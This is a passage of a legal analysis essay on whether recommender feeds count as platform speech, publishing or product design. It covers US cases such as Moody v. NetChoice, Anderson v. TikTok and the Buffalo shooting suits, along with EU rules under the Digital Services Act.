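Davila and his critics disagree about *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, added that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to decide which posts its main feed includes and in what order. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* points out that she reached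 this view without discussing the algorithms. Justice Samuel Alito regarded this part of her opinion as non-binding.

In a footnote, Kagan declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave online, without regard to any independent content standards. Few large feeds fit that description completely. X, for example, filters out posts that break its rules and then ranks the rest mostly by predicted behaviour. Meta argues that the exception therefore can't apply to a feed like Facebook's. Davila replied that one moderation decision in the process doesn't make the whole feed expressive.

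Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Kagan but wrote separately about delegation. In her view, if a company's owners decide to remove certain posts and an algorithm carries out the decision, the result expresses the owners' view. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes the choice when owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to decide what is hateful.

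This doubt doesn't arise when a newspaper's owner hires an editor, because the editor is a person too. With an AI tool, the answer may depend on how much of the judgement the instruction contains. An instruction to "remove posts that use these twelve slurs" leaves little for the software to judge, whereas "remove whatever is bad for people" leaves nearly everything. X's current system is somewhere in between, because its model learns for itself what is relevant but staff still set the weights.

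In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), decided soon after *Moody*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim about a video it had recommended. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, as *Moody* suggested, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech, and Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided. The judges noted that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching, because TikTok would then have looked more like a host for other people's videos.

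One act can be both a company's expression and the publication of someone else's words, which weakens this argument. An anthology expresses its editor's taste even though other people wrote the poems. In its complaint about the California law, Meta (2025) described its feeds as "expressive choices" and compared them to a newspaper's opinion page. It can do so without claiming to have written the posts. The Andersons' lawyers had a good reply, though, because they objected less to the video's existence than to TikTok picking it for a ten-year-old.

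If *Anderson* is right, a company has to trade First Amendment protection for Section 230 protection, or the reverse. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* observes that Davila's ruling casts doubt on this trade. A company whose feed isn't its own speech loses First Amendment protection, and it could end up with neither if another court decides that Section 230 doesn't cover ranking.

### Automated editing of other people's speech

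Other courts have let companies keep both protections. Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. One victim's daughter later sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him racist material. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims under state law. The majority considered sorting and arranging posts to be part of publishing, whether an algorithm or a human editor does it.

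A New York appeals court took the same view in July 2025, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Buffalo. According to Mondaq's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social*, the court treated ranking both as publishing under Section 230 and as an editorial decision under the First Amendment. It warned that any other reading would mean "the end of the Internet as we know it". That seems exaggerated, since a service could still host posts and show them in chronological order.

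Some judges treat recommending content as publishing only because precedent requires it. In *Doe v. Meta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta under its settled law on Section 230, but two of the judges wrote separately to question that law. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Judge Marsha Berzon would have limited "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, which would exclude recommending content or connecting users to each other. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* predicts that the disagreement between courts will reach the Supreme Court.

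Berzon's distinction is easy to apply to a service such as a blog host, which can publish a page without recommending it to anyone, but harder to apply to a feed. When X narrows more than 100 million posts to 35, it recommends posts by choosing which ones to show. Her rule would still work if courts treated keeping a post available at its own address as publishing, and anything the service did to bring people to it as promotion. But by that standard even a chronological feed promotes the newest posts, so courts would need another reason to treat ranking by predicted engagement differently.

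### Designed products

Plaintiffs can avoid the dispute over publishing if their complaint is about how a company built its app. After three young men died in a high-speed car crash, parents sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead because a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product doesn't depend on what anyone publishes with it.

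One way to tell a design claim from a publishing claim is to imagine that every item in the feed is harmless and see whether the complaint remains. A teenager who loses sleep because autoplay keeps starting videos would still have a complaint if they were all gentle cooking videos, but the Andersons would have had none if the recommender had shown their daughter only cooking videos. By this test, claims about autoplay, infinite scroll and night-time notifications are mostly design claims, while claims that a recommender chose dangerous items are mostly publishing claims.

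TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* argues that autoplay and infinite scroll are editorial decisions about how to display posts, and that a lawsuit over them would punish websites for being too effective at publishing. This argument is stronger for the choice of the next video than for autoplay itself, because a court can hold a company responsible for starting a video automatically without treating the company as the publisher of the video's content.

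Several courts accepted design claims in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who said that compulsive use of their apps since childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. On 10 April, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case over Instagram go ahead because the case concerned Meta's own conduct, not its users' posts. That ruling settled only whether the state could bring the case.

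In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The case was partly about what Meta had told the public about safety, so the sum doesn't measure the harm its ranking did. On 6 August, the New Mexico trial court held that Section 230 doesn't protect product design, algorithms or engagement features, according to a Mondaq article.

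Attorneys general from many states also sued Meta in 2023 over features they said drive excessive use by children and teenagers. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The same month, Meta reached a multistate settlement over claims that its platforms had harmed young users. International Business Times reports that Meta could pay states up to $17.1 billion, with part of the money conditional on YouTube and TikTok taking similar steps. Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Teenagers can choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm, and parents can make it the default. The states obtained these changes without a final ruling on whether the feed is a product, a publication or speech.

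### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and wounded three others. Survivors and victims' families sued social media companies, alleging that addictive platforms had helped radicalise him. A trial judge let the cases proceed in 2024. The appeals court then dismissed them under Section 230, in the opinion Lindley wrote.

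On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but mostly for a different reason. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) explains that the majority didn't decide whether Section 230 protected Google, Meta, Reddit and Snap. The Times of Israel's *Social media companies not liable for 2022 Buffalo far-right mass shooting* reported that the court had let stand a ruling that these companies were immune, which is accurate only about the result.

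In the opinion quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026), the majority upheld the dismissal of the claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan on Section 230 grounds. The plaintiffs had argued that Section 230 didn't apply because the services were addictive, but they never specified which features made them so. For Meta, Google, YouTube, Reddit and the other remaining companies, the majority held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms. It reasoned that the acts of the gunman, Gendron, were so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths.

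Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, gave her reasons in a separate opinion. Gendron had planned the attack in detail, and she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She feared that liability would become very broad if a correlation between social media use and some users' crimes were enough. She also observed that the plaintiffs' case relied on the racist material Gendron had seen as well as on the platforms' design.

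A company might well foresee that a few of its many users will commit violence after months of seeing extremist posts, even if it can't tell which ones. Such statistical knowledge can be enough to put a company at fault, as in the discussion of Matthias's lift. The Buffalo majority required a closer connection between the design and the particular kind of crime. This rule limits legal liability, so it doesn't establish that the companies acted well or that their recommenders had no influence on Gendron.

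The ruling also leaves other design claims open, because the majority limited its conclusion in a footnote to cases where the design harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) had listed whether social media platforms are products among the questions in the appeal, but the majority's short opinion decided the case on other points. Halligan and the three dissenters, led by Judge Jenny Rivera, thought the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies designed addictive products. Four of the seven judges therefore accepted that part of the case against companies such as Meta and YouTube, though not in a single opinion that binds lower courts.

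### Duties on operators in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes duties on operators without settling whether a feed is speech. It defines a recommender system as a fully or partially automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, or otherwise to determine its order or prominence. The system doesn't have to learn, personalise or have a goal to meet this definition. Platforms must state in plain language the main parameters they use, why some matter more than others, and what options users have to change them. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

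The very large platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors and mental health. They have to consider risks from their own algorithms and from how people use or manipulate the service. Operators must therefore look for and respond to a harm even if it emerged from many people's behaviour. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so.

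The Commission has begun to enforce the Act against the design of feeds. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender breached the Act, because the company had not properly assessed how they might encourage compulsive use. TikTok can respond to this view, which is not a finding of liability. National courts can also apply the Act. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to preserve that choice, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled feed.

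Under the Act, a hosting service is generally not liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that recommending videos according to users' profiles or preferences doesn't by itself show that a platform knows about particular illegal videos.

A new Product Liability Directive may give injured people another route to compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective ones without proof of fault. The Directive covers software, including online software, and medically recognised harm to mental health. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. But the Directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of a media file, as a product.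 It therefore seems possible to claim that ranking software was defective, but not that a video was. No court has yet ruled on such a claim about a feed. Claimants will also have to show that the defect caused their injury, although judges can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

### Who answers for a dangerous video

Suppose a 14-year-old boy in the United States burns his hand copying a stunt from a video that his feed recommended. His chances of winning a lawsuit against the company, and the state's power to restrict the feed, depend on how the court classifies it.

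| Description of the feed | The boy's claim against the company | The state's power to restrict the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Weak, if he says the company helped the creator do wrong | *Taamneh* didn't consider this |
| Mirror | Unsettled | Strong, under Davila's order |
| The company's own speech | Section 230 is no defence, under *Anderson* | Limited by the First Amendment |
| Editing of other people's speech | Section 230 bars it, under *M.P.* | Limited by the First Amendment, on Lindley's view |
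| Designed product | Can go ahead if he shows that the design caused the injury | Depends on whether the design expresses anything |

Section 230 doesn't protect the person who made the video, so a court that dismisses the claim against the company leaves the creator as the main person to sue. That lawsuit may recover little if the creator is anonymous or has no money. Describing the feed as a product makes the company more likely to have to pay, but the company can then argue that the boy was careless or that his parents should have supervised him.

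None of these courts treats the algorithm as the responsible party. It has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it and it can't pay damages. Barrett came closest when she asked whether a choice made by an AI tool still counts as its owner's speech, but if it doesn't, the company loses a defence and the tool still has no legal duty. Davila called the choice of items "a creation of an algorithm", yet the companies still have to obey the California law. Judges can therefore accept that software made a choice no employee made and still hold the operator responsible for running it.

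Liability can also depend on whether the injured person used the feed. Halligan thought that young people whose mental health suffers because of a platform's design might have a claim, but distinguished them from people harmed by what a user later does. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the Buffalo families, objected that by this logic Gendron could sue over his own addiction while the people he harmed could not, WXXI News reported. Halligan's rule allows that in principle, but Gendron would have to prove that the design had harmed him, and a court might well refuse to compensate him for the consequences of his own crime.
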